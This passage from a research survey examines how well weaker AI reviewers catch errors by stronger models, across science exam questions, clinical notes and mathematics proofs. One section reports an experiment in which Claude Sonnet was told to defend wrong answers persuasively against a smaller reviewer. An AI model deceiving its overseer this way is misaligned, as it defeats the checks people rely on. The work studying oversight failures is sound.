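These counts give the explanation little support. GPT-5.4-mini caught every chemistry error, but it accepted only 15 of the 93 chemistry answers, and a reviewer that accepts so few would catch most errors of any kind. GPT-5.4 made only four errors in physics, so most of the withheld answers were bound to be right. Haiku accepted nine wrong chemistry answers, which suggests that chemistry errors are not especially easy to spot. The 19 biology questions are too few to add much.

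Planted errors of known types are better evidence. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), model reviewers caught 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented content, but only 30% to 68% of missing premises. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) planted 95 errors in proofs from 15 fields and had GPT-5.5, with web search, judge each proof in one call. It caught all nine circular arguments and 95% of the arithmetic errors, but only 62.5% of the hidden premises. Hidden and false premises are different errors, but to catch either, the reviewer has to think of something the text does not supply. GPT-5.5 also caught 90% of the fabricated citations. These are errors of knowledge that web search can expose, so the distinction probably matters most for reviewers that can't look things up.

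On Humanity's Last Exam, the reviewer's missing knowledge seems to have led mainly to false alarms. When Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed GPT-5.5, it detected about 60% of errors in both mathematics and biology with medicine, but its false-alarm rate was 15% in mathematics and 43% in biology with medicine. Zhou and colleagues also found false alarms on hard questions, as did Recchia and colleagues in Lojban.

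### When acceptance points the wrong way

Sedoc and colleagues propose that Haiku failed on Humanity's Last Exam because it challenged the claims it partly recognised and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. Haiku would then most readily accept Sonnet's answers to the hardest questions, where Sonnet was most often wrong.

The same three researchers have since worked out when this kind of questioning can succeed. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a human reviewer who accepts an answer only after it passes *n* checks. Let *q* be the highest probability that a wrong answer passes a check the reviewer carries out correctly. Let *c* be the lowest probability that the reviewer does carry it out correctly, and *a* the lowest probability that the author replies adequately when its answer is right. Then

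probability of accepting a wrong answer ≤ [1 − *c*(1 − *q*)]ⁿ

probability of accepting a right answer ≥ (*ac*)ⁿ

With *q* = 0.5, *c* = 0.95, *a* = 0.99 and five checks, the reviewer accepts at most 4% of wrong answers and at least 74% of right ones. If none of the reviewer's questions could expose the false premise, *q* is 1, and the upper limit on accepting wrong answers is 100% however many checks there are. Right answers can still fail a check because of a clumsy reply or a reviewer's mistake, so accepted answers could be more likely to be wrong than rejected ones. Haiku chose its own questions and followed no fixed rule for accepting answers, so these guarantees don't apply to it, but the formulas show how such an inversion could arise.

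It is less certain that one did arise. Zhang and colleagues give the 7.1-point difference a 95% interval from 13.9 points below zero to 0.1 above. Part of the difference comes from Sonnet correcting itself, which raised its right answers from 96 to 103, because every correction counts towards the withheld group. Judged by first answers, the difference shrinks to about 5 points. It is safer to conclude that Haiku's acceptance gave users no useful information, since Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and 25% of the right ones.

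Zhang and colleagues also offer Haiku's lack of knowledge only as a possible explanation, since nobody has yet analysed which sub-claims it challenged. Another possible explanation is that many of Sonnet's right answers were lucky guesses, since it got only one question in five right. The argument for a lucky guess is no sounder than the argument for a wrong answer, so a reviewer that judges arguments would have little basis for telling them apart.

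GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on the same questions, but both models had changed, so a more knowledgeable reviewer is only part of the difference. *Trust but Verify* also reports a 4.3-point advantage for accepted answers when Sonnet reviewed Claude Opus 4.6. Zhang and colleagues later noted that the records for this pair omit changes of answer, which makes the figure impossible to compute. Results for single fields are even less reliable. In engineering, GPT-5.5's accepted answers did 24.3 points worse than the rest, but there were only 25 questions, and changing the outcome of two answers in each group would reverse the result.

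### Noticing the failure without an answer key

On Humanity's Last Exam, the difference in accuracy between accepted and withheld answers collapsed. Sedoc and colleagues conclude that even someone who doesn't know the right answers could take this collapse as a warning that the questions are beyond the reviewer's ability. They are mistaken, because nobody can calculate the difference without an answer key, as Zhang and colleagues point out in the later paper.

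A user can see how often the reviewer accepts answers without having an answer key, but this rate is a poor guide to reliability. Haiku accepted fewer answers on the harder questions. However, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 43% of answers on GPQA Diamond, and 97.6% of those were right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, and 59.0% of those were right.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a warning method that works without an answer key. It uses the fact that two judges that disagree can't both be right. The pattern of disagreement can sometimes prove that at least one judge falls below a required standard, though not which one. The method can't detect when judges agree on a wrong answer.

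The practical alternative is to have an expert mark a sample. Marking 50 accepted and 50 withheld answers would measure the difference between the two groups to within about 20 points. That is enough to distinguish the 32-point advantage on GPQA Diamond from no advantage, but not to detect a small one.

The protocol also assumes an honest author that defends its best answer. To test what happens without one, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answers to GPQA Diamond and told it to argue for a wrong option. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that its reviewer was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, though the difference could be due to chance.

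These rates, 6% and 9%, are lower than the 15% of Sonnet's honest first mistakes that Haiku accepted in the further run. This doesn't mean a dishonest author is safer, because Sonnet had to defend wrong answers to all 198 questions, including many easy ones, whereas its honest mistakes were on questions that were hard for it and probably for Haiku too. A model trained to persuade might also get more wrong answers accepted than one following a short instruction.

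### Asking the same model several times

Repeated sampling, also called self-consistency, needs no reviewer. The author model answers the question several times, and the user trusts the answer if the attempts agree. Sedoc and colleagues had Sonnet answer each GPQA Diamond question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. Haiku with the stricter instructions accepted 65% of answers, of which 89.9% were right. The advantage of cross-examination is mainly lower cost, because it used about six calls instead of eight and the reviewer's calls went to a smaller model.

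However, repeated sampling and Haiku's review miss different errors. Haiku's review withheld eight of the 12 wrong answers on which Sonnet's attempts all agreed. Both methods approved the answers to 54% of the questions, and 96.3% of those answers were right. But the review also withheld 27 right answers that repeated sampling had approved. Haiku's approval alone was weak evidence that an answer was right. On the 22 questions where Haiku accepted an answer but the repeated attempts disagreed, the accepted answer was right 59.1% of the time.

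A model's repeated attempts at a question can agree on a wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. When at least 80% of the attempts by GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, agreed on a GPQA Diamond answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched step-by-step reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models. On GPQA Diamond, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to a question matched from 65% to 77% in the smaller model and from 61% to 74% in the larger. The models also made fewer errors when they reasoned, so voting was no less useful overall, but the remaining errors are harder to find by asking again.

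Whether direct review or comparing repeated attempts catches more errors depends on the type of error. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), models that checked tax questions for contradictory facts flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions, while disagreement between three attempts at solving flagged only 11% to 35%. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), disagreement between eight attempts caught 67% of the wrong claims about formation energy, a measure of a compound's stability, which was more than a frontier model caught when judging without tools. A model that hasn't learned a number tends to produce a different one each time, so comparing its attempts reveals the error. A reviewer that hasn't learned the number either has nothing to check the answer against.

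### Certifying an answer or declining it

Saldivar and Slivinski's system, Theoria, takes a more elaborate approach. One model writes an answer and another rewrites it as a series of small steps, each of which must rest on a citation, a computation or a fact given in the question. Judge models check whether that justification covers everything the step changes. The system certifies the answer if every step passes and declines if repairs fail. The format is meant to expose hidden premises, and it raised detection of those among the planted errors from 62.5% to 90.6%.

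Cross-examination by a weaker model did not make the certified answers more accurate than simpler review did. On 185 questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, Theoria certified 57% of the answers, and 91.4% of those matched the answer key. The model that wrote the answers, which could search the web, was right on 83.8% of all the questions. When Saldivar and Slivinski had single models score each answer and kept the same number of top-scoring ones, 92.4% and 93.3% were right.

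Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested the system with smaller open-weight models on 100 GPQA Diamond questions. The model writing the answers got 56.3% right on its first attempt. The system certified 35% of answers, and 87.6% of those were right. They compared this with repeated sampling, which could make eight attempts with about the same amount of generated text. Repeated sampling also selected 35% of the questions, and got 82.9% of those right. The 4.8-point difference has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the study doesn't show that step-by-step checking is better. Qwen3-14B both wrote the answers and judged the steps, so there was no expertise gap for the checking to overcome.

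Many of the declines happened before a judge saw the proof, so they are not evidence about whether the answer was right. In a separate diagnostic run, 52 of the 88 questions that ran to completion ended this way because the rewriting model produced a badly formed proof. An outside model judged 34 of the 105 certified arguments faulty, though 25 of those had the right final answer. No person checked these verdicts, so some of the reported faults may be the outside model's mistakes.

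### What to do with the withheld answers

*RADE* (2026) lists what a system can do when it withholds an answer: ask the user for missing information, retrieve another source, run a tool, call a more capable model or request human review. Passing hard cases to a stronger model or a person is called escalation. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) applies this to reviewers by moving from one judge model to another when confidence is low, and it guarantees a rate of agreement with human judgments. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), the system estimates the author model's chance of success while that model is still working and escalates if the estimate is low.

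Sedoc and colleagues suggest escalating withheld answers but did not build this stage. Escalation can't correct an error that the reviewer has accepted, so their figures show the most it could achieve. If an expert got every withheld question right, the 24 wrong answers that Haiku accepted in the main run on GPQA Diamond would limit overall accuracy to 88%, and the seven it accepted in the further run would limit it to 96%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the expert would have to answer 355 of the 513 questions, and accuracy still couldn't exceed 74%, because 134 of the 158 accepted answers were wrong. Accepting 158 answers at random would have let through about 128 wrong answers.

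## Finding errors in clinical notes and diagnoses

A clinical note can describe a patient's symptoms accurately but name the wrong bacterium, and nothing in the wording indicates the mistake. Most tests of medical reviewers plant one such error in a note and ask a model whether the note is correct. These tests measure how well a general or medical model applies its knowledge of the field when reviewing. Because they have no author model, they don't measure how hard it is to review a more expert author.

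### Pairs of notes that differ by one sentence

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, five of them tuned for medicine. It used pairs of notes that describe the same case and differ by one sentence. In one pair, the correct note gives *Haemophilus influenzae* as the cause of an infection, and the incorrect one gives *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. The model sees each note separately and has to accept the correct one and flag the incorrect one.

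The both-correct rate is the share of pairs in which the model gets both notes right. A model that flags every note or accepts every note scores zero. Flipping a coin for each note scores 25% on average.

Researchers in this area often report F1 instead. It combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

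If half the notes contain an error, a model that flags every note has a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 100%. This gives it a moderate-looking F1 of 0.67, even though it hasn't distinguished any wrong notes from correct ones. Gemma 3-4B, a small general model from Google, flagged nearly every note, with averages of 94.2% of the wrong notes and 92.8% of the correct ones. On the test set from MEDEC, a public collection of notes with planted errors, Gemma 3-4B and two other small models had the three highest F1 scores, all above 0.65, and the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%.

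Across four test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese, only two of the 15 models averaged above 25%: the general model Qwen3-32B (28.0%) and the medical model UltraMedical 70B (25.7%).

This doesn't mean that 13 models were worse than guessing. A coin also gets 25% of pairs exactly backwards, accepting the wrong note and flagging the correct one, and the models did this much less often. The two outcomes are related by

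both-correct rate − share of pairs backwards = detection rate − false-alarm rate

MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, got 23.1% of pairs right. It flagged 61.2% of wrong notes and 44.0% of correct ones, so it must have flagged only the correct note in about 6% of pairs. In the remaining 71% or so, it gave both notes the same verdict. This is weak discrimination, but better than chance. Mistral 7B flagged about 89% of both kinds of note, so it did not discriminate between them.

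A model that gives both notes the same verdict may be responding to the text they share, or may just tend toward flagging or accepting. This tendency varied with the language and the instructions. Qwen3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. When Zhang and Beheshti told the models to prefer "no error" in ambiguous cases, seven of the 15 went from flagging at least 60% of notes to fewer than 40% on at least one test set. The instruction changed which mistakes the models made, but at least 13 still averaged below 25%.

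Some of the false alarms may be defensible. Two of the four test sets come from *MedErrBench*. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built them mainly from medical licensing exams. For each question, they kept the right answer and one wrong option, and used a language model to write each into the same case. Two clinicians who reviewed the notes found problems in 5% to 6.5% of the Chinese items, most often with units of measurement. In an Arabic set that Zhang and Beheshti did not use, the clinicians found problems in about 12% of items, including outdated procedures and clinically inappropriate corrections.

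Ma and colleagues revised the items that the clinicians questioned, but turning exam questions into notes creates another problem. Exam questions usually ask for the best of several options. A note leaves out the other options, so a reader may find the second-best treatment acceptable or the best one debatable.

### Locating an error and judging it

When a model flagged both notes in a pair, Zhang and Beheshti checked which words it had quoted as evidence. On the MEDEC notes, the quotation from the note with the error overlapped with the false sentence in 69% of these pairs, against 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. In 38% of the pairs, the model quoted the relevant sentence from both notes. For example, it would object to *Streptococcus pneumoniae* in one note and *Haemophilus influenzae* in the other. Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the models can locate an error but can't judge it.

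Locating errors may take less skill than this suggests. A note based on an exam question often has one sentence that states the diagnosis or treatment, which is the obvious place for an error. A model that always quoted that sentence would locate many errors without detecting anything wrong. Zhang and Beheshti concede that some of the effect may come from how much certain terms stand out.

The answer format may also have encouraged false alarms. The model had to quote the faulty words, or write "NA", before giving its reasoning and verdict. Once it has quoted a sentence as faulty, it is likely to argue that the sentence is wrong.

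Ma and colleagues scored models on whether they identified the sentence containing the error, and found large differences between them. On the English notes, GPT-4o gave the right verdict 59.6% of the time but scored only 34.6% for location. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 58.2% for verdicts and 57.7% for location. Evidently, not all models can locate errors reliably, at least in some answer formats.

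Zhang and Beheshti suggest that models that flag many notes could screen them for a clinician, who would supply the judgment the models lack. This only saves work if the model leaves a good share of the correct notes unflagged. Gemma 3-4B would flag 93% of the correct notes, so the clinician would still read nearly everything.

### Medical and general models as reviewers

Five of the models were tuned for medicine, and each has a general counterpart of similar size. The table lists the medical model's result first and the general model's second, as percentages averaged over the four test sets. The false-alarm rates and balanced accuracies are calculated from the published averages.

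| Medical / general model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Both-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B / Gemma 3-27B | 61.2 / 85.2 | 44.0 / 79.0 | 58.6 / 53.1 | 23.1 / 10.2 |
| MedGemma 4B / Gemma 3-4B | 66.5 / 94.2 | 61.4 / 92.8 | 52.6 / 50.7 | 15.0 / 4.6 |
| UltraMedical 70B / Llama 3.1-70B | 47.0 / 63.6 | 26.5 / 48.6 | 60.3 / 57.5 | 25.7 / 20.0 |
| UltraMedical 8B / Llama 3.1-8B | 43.4 / 70.9 | 35.0 / 65.5 | 54.2 / 52.7 | 20.0 / 14.6 |
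| MediPhi 4B / Phi-4-mini | 87.4 / 86.1 | 84.6 / 81.6 | 51.4 / 52.3 | 10.7 / 12.7 |

The medical model had the higher both-correct rate in four of the five comparisons, and MedGemma 27B's rate was more than double Gemma 3-27B's. The gains in balanced accuracy were much smaller, between about 1.5 and 5.5 percentage points. Medical tuning mainly changed how readily the models flagged a note. In the same four comparisons, the medical model caught fewer errors than its counterpart but raised far fewer false alarms. MediPhi was the exception. It flagged slightly more notes than Phi-4-mini and got fewer pairs right.

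The comparisons are also not perfectly matched. The UltraMedical models derive from Llama 3, while their counterparts are from the later Llama 3.1 series.

Ma and colleagues found no consistent advantage for medical models. On their English notes, MedGemma 27B gave the right verdict 54.3% of the time, a small HuatuoGPT model 57.4%, and GPT-4o-mini 66.4%. Doubao-1.5, a general model from China, did best at 77.9%. This doesn't contradict the results in the table, because Ma and colleagues did not compare the medical models with closely related general models. However, someone choosing a reviewer can pick from all the available models, and the best one may well be general.

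### Judges that approved bad answers

In the study that included the five-day-old boy's case, the medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, was the worst judge. Ajmal M. and colleagues collected 142 outputs that a panel of two physicians and two senior medical interns had given very low marks. Four models then marked these outputs. They were given the full case, the marking scheme and the correct diagnosis, and a mark of at least 0.75 out of 1 counted as approval. GPT-4o-mini approved 47.9% of the outputs, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B approved 56.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B approved 88.7%. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B approved all 138 outputs for which it produced a valid mark.

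Each of the 142 outputs scored 0.25 or less on at least one of the marking scheme's seven parts. These parts include the reasoning about alternative diagnoses and the clarity of the writing, so not every output contains a wrong diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini approved 15.5% of the answers with a wrong diagnosis, but 97.0% of those that the experts had marked down for their reasoning about alternatives.

This difference makes sense, because a judge given the correct diagnosis can compare the two names. The reference answer helps much less in deciding whether the author considered the right alternatives. But Llama-3.1-8B did poorly even at comparing the names, approving 81.0% of the wrong diagnoses.

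Model size doesn't explain why medical tuning looks helpful in one study and harmful in the other. MedGemma 4B and UltraMedical 8B are no larger than HuatuoGPT, and both got more pairs right than their general counterparts.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own work, is probably not the main reason judges approve bad answers, because Llama-3.1-8B wrote none of the answers and still approved most of the bad ones. HuatuoGPT did give its own answers an average of 0.882, while the other judges gave them 0.786, but a judge that marks everything generously would produce the same gap.

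A better explanation is that medical tuning often makes models more likely to accept what they review. This helps on paired notes, because the general models flag too many correct ones. Ajmal M. and colleagues gave their judges only bad outputs, so a more accepting judge could only do worse. If Zhang and Beheshti had used only the notes with errors, Gemma 3-27B would have beaten MedGemma 27B by 85.2% to 61.2%, and medical tuning would have looked harmful there too. HuatuoGPT would still have scored zero on paired notes if it had behaved the same way. The lack of good outputs matters more for GPT-4o-mini, because nobody knows how many it would have rejected.

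The tasks also require different skills. Judging a note without a reference answer takes medical knowledge, while applying a marking scheme takes the ability to follow instructions carefully, and tuning on medical text can weaken that ability. Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) saw signs of this in *Med-HEAL* with BioMistral-7B, a model tuned on medical research papers. When they asked it to find errors in its own answers about hospital records, it could not follow the instructions and often produced unrelated biomedical text. Part of the problem was its short context window, which the records alone could largely fill.

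The same study had GPT-4o judge answers from BioMistral, a medical specialist model, to 962 questions about discharge summaries, the documents hospitals write when patients leave. The errors were natural, but there was probably no expertise gap, since GPT-4o is far more capable than BioMistral and also had reference answers. GPT-4o rejected 348 of BioMistral's answers. On a sample of 100, its verdict matched the majority vote of three medical students 94 times. Each student matched that majority 80 to 89 times, even though their own vote counted toward it.

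Going by the published counts, GPT-4o appears to have rejected 11 of the 13 wrong answers in this sample and four of the 87 right ones. That breakdown is doubtful because one printed count contradicts the others. Liao and colleagues also say the sample contained 37 answers that GPT-4o had rejected, but this breakdown gives only 15.

GPT-4o's explanations were sometimes worse than its verdicts. One question asked what had caused a patient's thigh fracture and how the doctors had treated it. The reference answer gave the cause as a medication and the treatment as a total hip replacement. BioMistral gave the cause as a fall and the treatment as a surgically inserted nail. GPT-4o correctly rejected BioMistral's answer, but its explanation corrected the spelling of the drug in the reference answer and stated that surgeons typically treat such fractures with a nail. It drew on general medical knowledge,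 although the question was about what happened to this patient. A clinician who relied on the explanation could have left BioMistral's mistake about the operation uncorrected.

### Frontier models compared with doctors

Greater general ability can make up for a lack of medical tuning. Zhang and Beheshti also ran GPT-5 mini, a smaller general model from OpenAI, on the MEDEC notes. It got 42.3% of pairs right, while UltraMedical 70B, the best of the open-weight models on these notes, got 24.3%. These results come from two runs on a single test set, and GPT-5 mini and the other models may have seen the exam questions in training.

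*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) tested larger models on the same 597 exam-based notes and on 328 real hospital notes in which annotators had planted errors. The table shows the percentage of notes on which each reviewer gave the right verdict. The two doctors' results come from MEDEC's creators.

| Reviewer | Exam-based notes | Hospital notes | Both |
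|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 57.6 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5, optimised instructions | 81.6 | 72.9 | 78.5 |
| Grok 4 | 69.4 | 63.7 | 67.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5 | 71.9 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.2 | 53.4 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, optimised instructions | 70.0 | 67.1 | 69.0 |

With the benchmark's standard instructions, all the models did worse overall than both doctors. Myles and colleagues closed most of this gap for GPT-5 by using an automated process to improve the instructions. The reviewer model judged batches of notes from a training set of 2,189, and another model (or another copy of the same one) read its mistakes and rewrote the instructions. The program kept the versions that did best on a separate set of notes.

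The improvement came from fewer false alarms. Qwen3-32B flagged 76.2% of the correct exam-based notes before the change and far fewer afterwards, while catching only slightly fewer errors. The best instructions for GPT-5 were to correct only clearly wrong statements and not to treat acceptable variations in practice as errors. This fits the suspicion that some false alarms are reasonable objections to debatable decisions.

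This seems to conflict with Zhang and Beheshti's finding that more cautious instructions hardly helped. The two studies can be roughly compared because both tested Qwen3-32B. The both-correct rate is at least the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. About half of the exam-based notes contain an error, so a reviewer with 70% accuracy on them must have a both-correct rate of at least about 40%. Under Zhang and Beheshti's instructions, Qwen3-32B's rate was 22.6%. Their cautious version discouraged flagging when in doubt, while the optimised instructions explained what counts as an error, which is probably why they worked better. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5's 81.6% accuracy implies a both-correct rate of at least 63%.

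It is debatable whether GPT-5 was still a generalist at this point. Its instructions included medical hints, for example that *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause of infection of the heart's right-sided valves. The instructions also came from thousands of notes that followed the same conventions as the test, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the benchmark. Familiarity with the exam-based notes can't explain all of the gain, because GPT-5 improved more on the hospital notes (about 15 points), which weren't used in the optimisation, than on the exam-based ones (about 10 points).

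Two doctors are too few to represent the profession, and their scores on the exam-based notes differed by more than 12 points. It's therefore safer to say that a leading general model with good instructions was about as accurate on these notes as the two doctors than to say which did better. The models all date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

### Checking summaries against the patient's record

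A discharge summary has to agree with the patient's record, and a reviewer that has the record can check this without redoing the diagnosis. *CuraView* (Ye, He et al., 2026) describes a system that does this. It organises the patient's diagnoses, medications, test results and other data into a network of linked facts. For each sentence of the summary, it retrieves the most relevant facts, and a reviewer model decides whether they support the sentence, contradict it or do neither. The reviewer is a specialist, a version of Qwen3-14B trained for this task, and it usually has an information advantage over the summary's writer.

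For training and testing, a language model rewrote true sentences so that they contradicted the record or added something not in it. For example, it might change 81 mg of aspirin to 325 mg. On 1,103 sentences about 50 patients, the trained reviewer detected 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were correct. The same model without the training detected 43.0% of the contradictions.

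Training made less difference when unsupported statements also counted as errors. The untrained model then detected 74.9%, and the trained one 83.5%. The untrained model may have noticed many of the contradictions but labelled them as merely unsupported. Qwen3-Plus, a larger general model given the same evidence, detected 83.3% on this broader measure, but only 54.4% of its flags were right, compared with 81.2% for the trained model. The trained model also had an advantage because it had learned from errors produced by the same process as those in the test.

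Some of this checking doesn't require a language model. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, split summaries into single statements and compared them with the record using fixed rules for numbers, dates, negation and logical consistency. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, their checker had 89% precision and 82% recall. Neither system can catch a mistake in the record itself, so a summary that repeats a doctor's wrong diagnosis will pass.

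Ye and colleagues also tried their system on naturally occurring errors. They had Meditron-7B, an open medical model, write summaries for 25 patients, and the trained reviewer flagged 45 of the 154 sentences (29%). No physician checked these flags, so the figure is not an error rate for Meditron, and Ye and colleagues call it a screening estimate.

Some of the flags may be wrong. The system labelled 38 of the 45 as invented facts, meaning statements with no basis in the record. This was the type it identified worst in the test with planted errors, with an F1 of 0.11, although it could have correctly flagged a sentence but given the wrong type. Missing evidence is also a weaker reason to flag a statement than a contradiction, because records are incomplete. In the earlier test, the system flagged a true statement that a patient had received intravenous fluids for dehydration. The discharge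 instructions implied the treatment, but the list of procedures did not mention it.

The system also missed a change from "chest pain" to "severe chest pain", because the record contained nothing to check the word "severe" against. Checking only the 45 flagged sentences would measure false flags but not missed errors, so a physician would need to read all 154 sentences against the records.

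## Grading competition mathematics proofs

A proof should contain everything needed to judge it, unlike a clinical note, which can be wrong because of a fact that is missing from it. A reviewer that can follow each step of a proof might therefore be able to check one it could never have found. Mathematics competitions are a good test of this because experts have graded many model-written proofs, usually on the olympiads' scale of 0 to 7 points.

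Most of these experiments compare several general-purpose reviewers on the same proofs. They show how much ability a reviewer needs, but only some of the results concern a reviewer weaker than the proof's author.

### How much smaller reviewers miss

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) tested two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The models judged olympiad proofs from three collections without seeing a reference answer or marking scheme. In two of the collections, only proofs with the full 7 points counted as correct.

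Balanced accuracy, averaged over the collections and three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the gap came from missed errors. The smaller models' detection rates were 13.3 percentage points lower on average than the frontier models', while their false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points.

The smaller models were also less consistent. Naik and colleagues ran each reviewer three times on every proof and counted how often all three verdicts matched. The smaller models were up to 25 points behind. The test is demanding, since a reviewer that accepts a particular proof nine times in ten will give three matching verdicts only 73% of the time. But someone who runs a reviewer only once needs to know how much the verdict depends on luck.

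The choice of prompt could matter more than the choice of model. One strict prompt, which instructs the reviewer to check each step and not to fill gaps, lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, mainly because it led the model to reject correct proofs. The averages above include this prompt, so they may understate how well a frontier model does with a suitable one.

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) reports a similar trade-off when GPT-OSS-120B judged contest proofs. Under a milder prompt, the model accepted 99% of the correct proofs, but only 46% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Under the strict prompt, it accepted only 45% of the correct proofs, but 94% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

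### Repeating the mistake and repairing the proof

Naik and colleagues read cases where reviewers had accepted flawed proofs and found two common patterns. In one, the reviewer repeats the flawed step as if it were sound. GPT-OSS-120B did this with a proof that combined two inequalities in an invalid way. A typical mistake of this kind is to subtract one inequality from another. For example, 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, but 5 − 3 is not greater than 4 − 0. Such a step looks like ordinary algebra, so a reviewer that only restates it can easily miss the error.

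In the other pattern, the reviewer silently repairs the proof, although a grader has to judge the argument as written. GPT-OSS-120B read a proof that did not cover every case, made up the missing justification itself, and accepted the proof.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives similar examples from a test in which mathematicians marked every step of solutions by frontier models. In one solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split a number into a whole number *m* and a fraction *β*. It dealt with odd *m* and *β* of at least 2/3, but overlooked even *m* with *β* below 1/3. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at one point, then treated them as equal everywhere. By that reasoning, *x*² and *x* would be the same function because they agree at *x* = 1. Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, accepted both steps.

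None of these mistakes requires obscure knowledge to spot, so it is plausible that small reviewers often have the ability to catch them but fail to use it. Naik and colleagues set out to test this.

### Twelve prompts and a vote

The researchers took 140 flawed proofs and 60 correct ones from IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 marked proofs. The experts' marks do not show where the errors are, so GPT-5 Mini located and explained them using a correct proof and the marking scheme. The researchers checked 15 of its 140 explanations. They then had Claude Code, a coding agent, repeatedly rewrite a set of prompts so that, for each flawed proof, at least one prompt would lead GPT-OSS-120B to the right error.

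The search produced 12 prompts. One tells the reviewer to pretend it knows little mathematics and not to fill gaps in the proof. Another tells it to look for a small counterexample to each lemma. A third uses the repairing habit by telling the reviewer to try to fix the proof and return "incorrect" if it needs any specific changes.

With all 12 prompts combined, GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of the 140 errors (the paper's introduction implies 135). With only the strictest prompt, which tells the model to assume a proof is wrong until every doubt is gone, it found 108. GPT-OSS-20B also found errors in 137 proofs using the same 12 prompts, but about 15% of those errors did not match the ones GPT-5 Mini had identified. Qwen3.5-35B found only 90.

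These results are weaker evidence of hidden ability than they seem, because Claude Code refined the prompts on the same 140 proofs. Naik and colleagues asked for general prompts, but some of the warnings look as if they came from particular proofs. One prompt mentions what happens when an edge is removed from a star-shaped graph, and another includes a warning against calling a triple "primitive" without checking. Such hints give a reviewer an advantage on these proofs. Qwen3.5-35B's result also suggests that the prompts suit some models much better than others.

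The prompts also rejected many correct proofs, up to 37.3% for a single prompt. A system that rejected a proof whenever any of the 12 prompts did would therefore reject at least that share of correct proofs.

Naik and colleagues therefore ran another search, this time for the best balanced accuracy. The resulting system calls the reviewer five times with a general grading prompt and once with each of seven specialised prompts. Some of the specialised prompts check individual steps or the conditions of theorems, while others apply different standards to geometry and number theory. The system accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable, so one or two overly strict verdicts are not enough to reject it.

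With this system, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on the ProofBench collection rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than the frontier models' scores. The share of proofs on which three runs agreed rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The other small models also improved, although the search had used only GPT-OSS-120B.

The variety of the prompts seems to have mattered. When Naik and colleagues merged all the instructions into one prompt, the reviewer did about as well as with an ordinary prompt. Running the best single prompt 12 times and taking a vote also did worse than using the varied set. Pandit and colleagues similarly found that a majority vote over as many as 16 quick runs of GPT-OSS-20B hardly helped, while letting the model reason for longer raised its score for judging steps from 59.7 to 70.9. But variety doesn't always help. When Mahdavi and colleagues chose the best of several proofs by averaging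 the scores of different judge models, they generally did no better than with the best single judge.

The small models had 12 calls and prompts tuned for the task, while the frontier models had one call and an off-the-shelf prompt, so these results do not establish that the small models had caught up. Frontier models might improve with the same treatment. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the vote missed 14% of flawed proofs, against 5% for GPT-5.2. It also rejected 14% of correct proofs, the lowest rate of any reviewer in that comparison, but the 200 proofs used in the search belong to the same collection.

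### When most proofs are wrong

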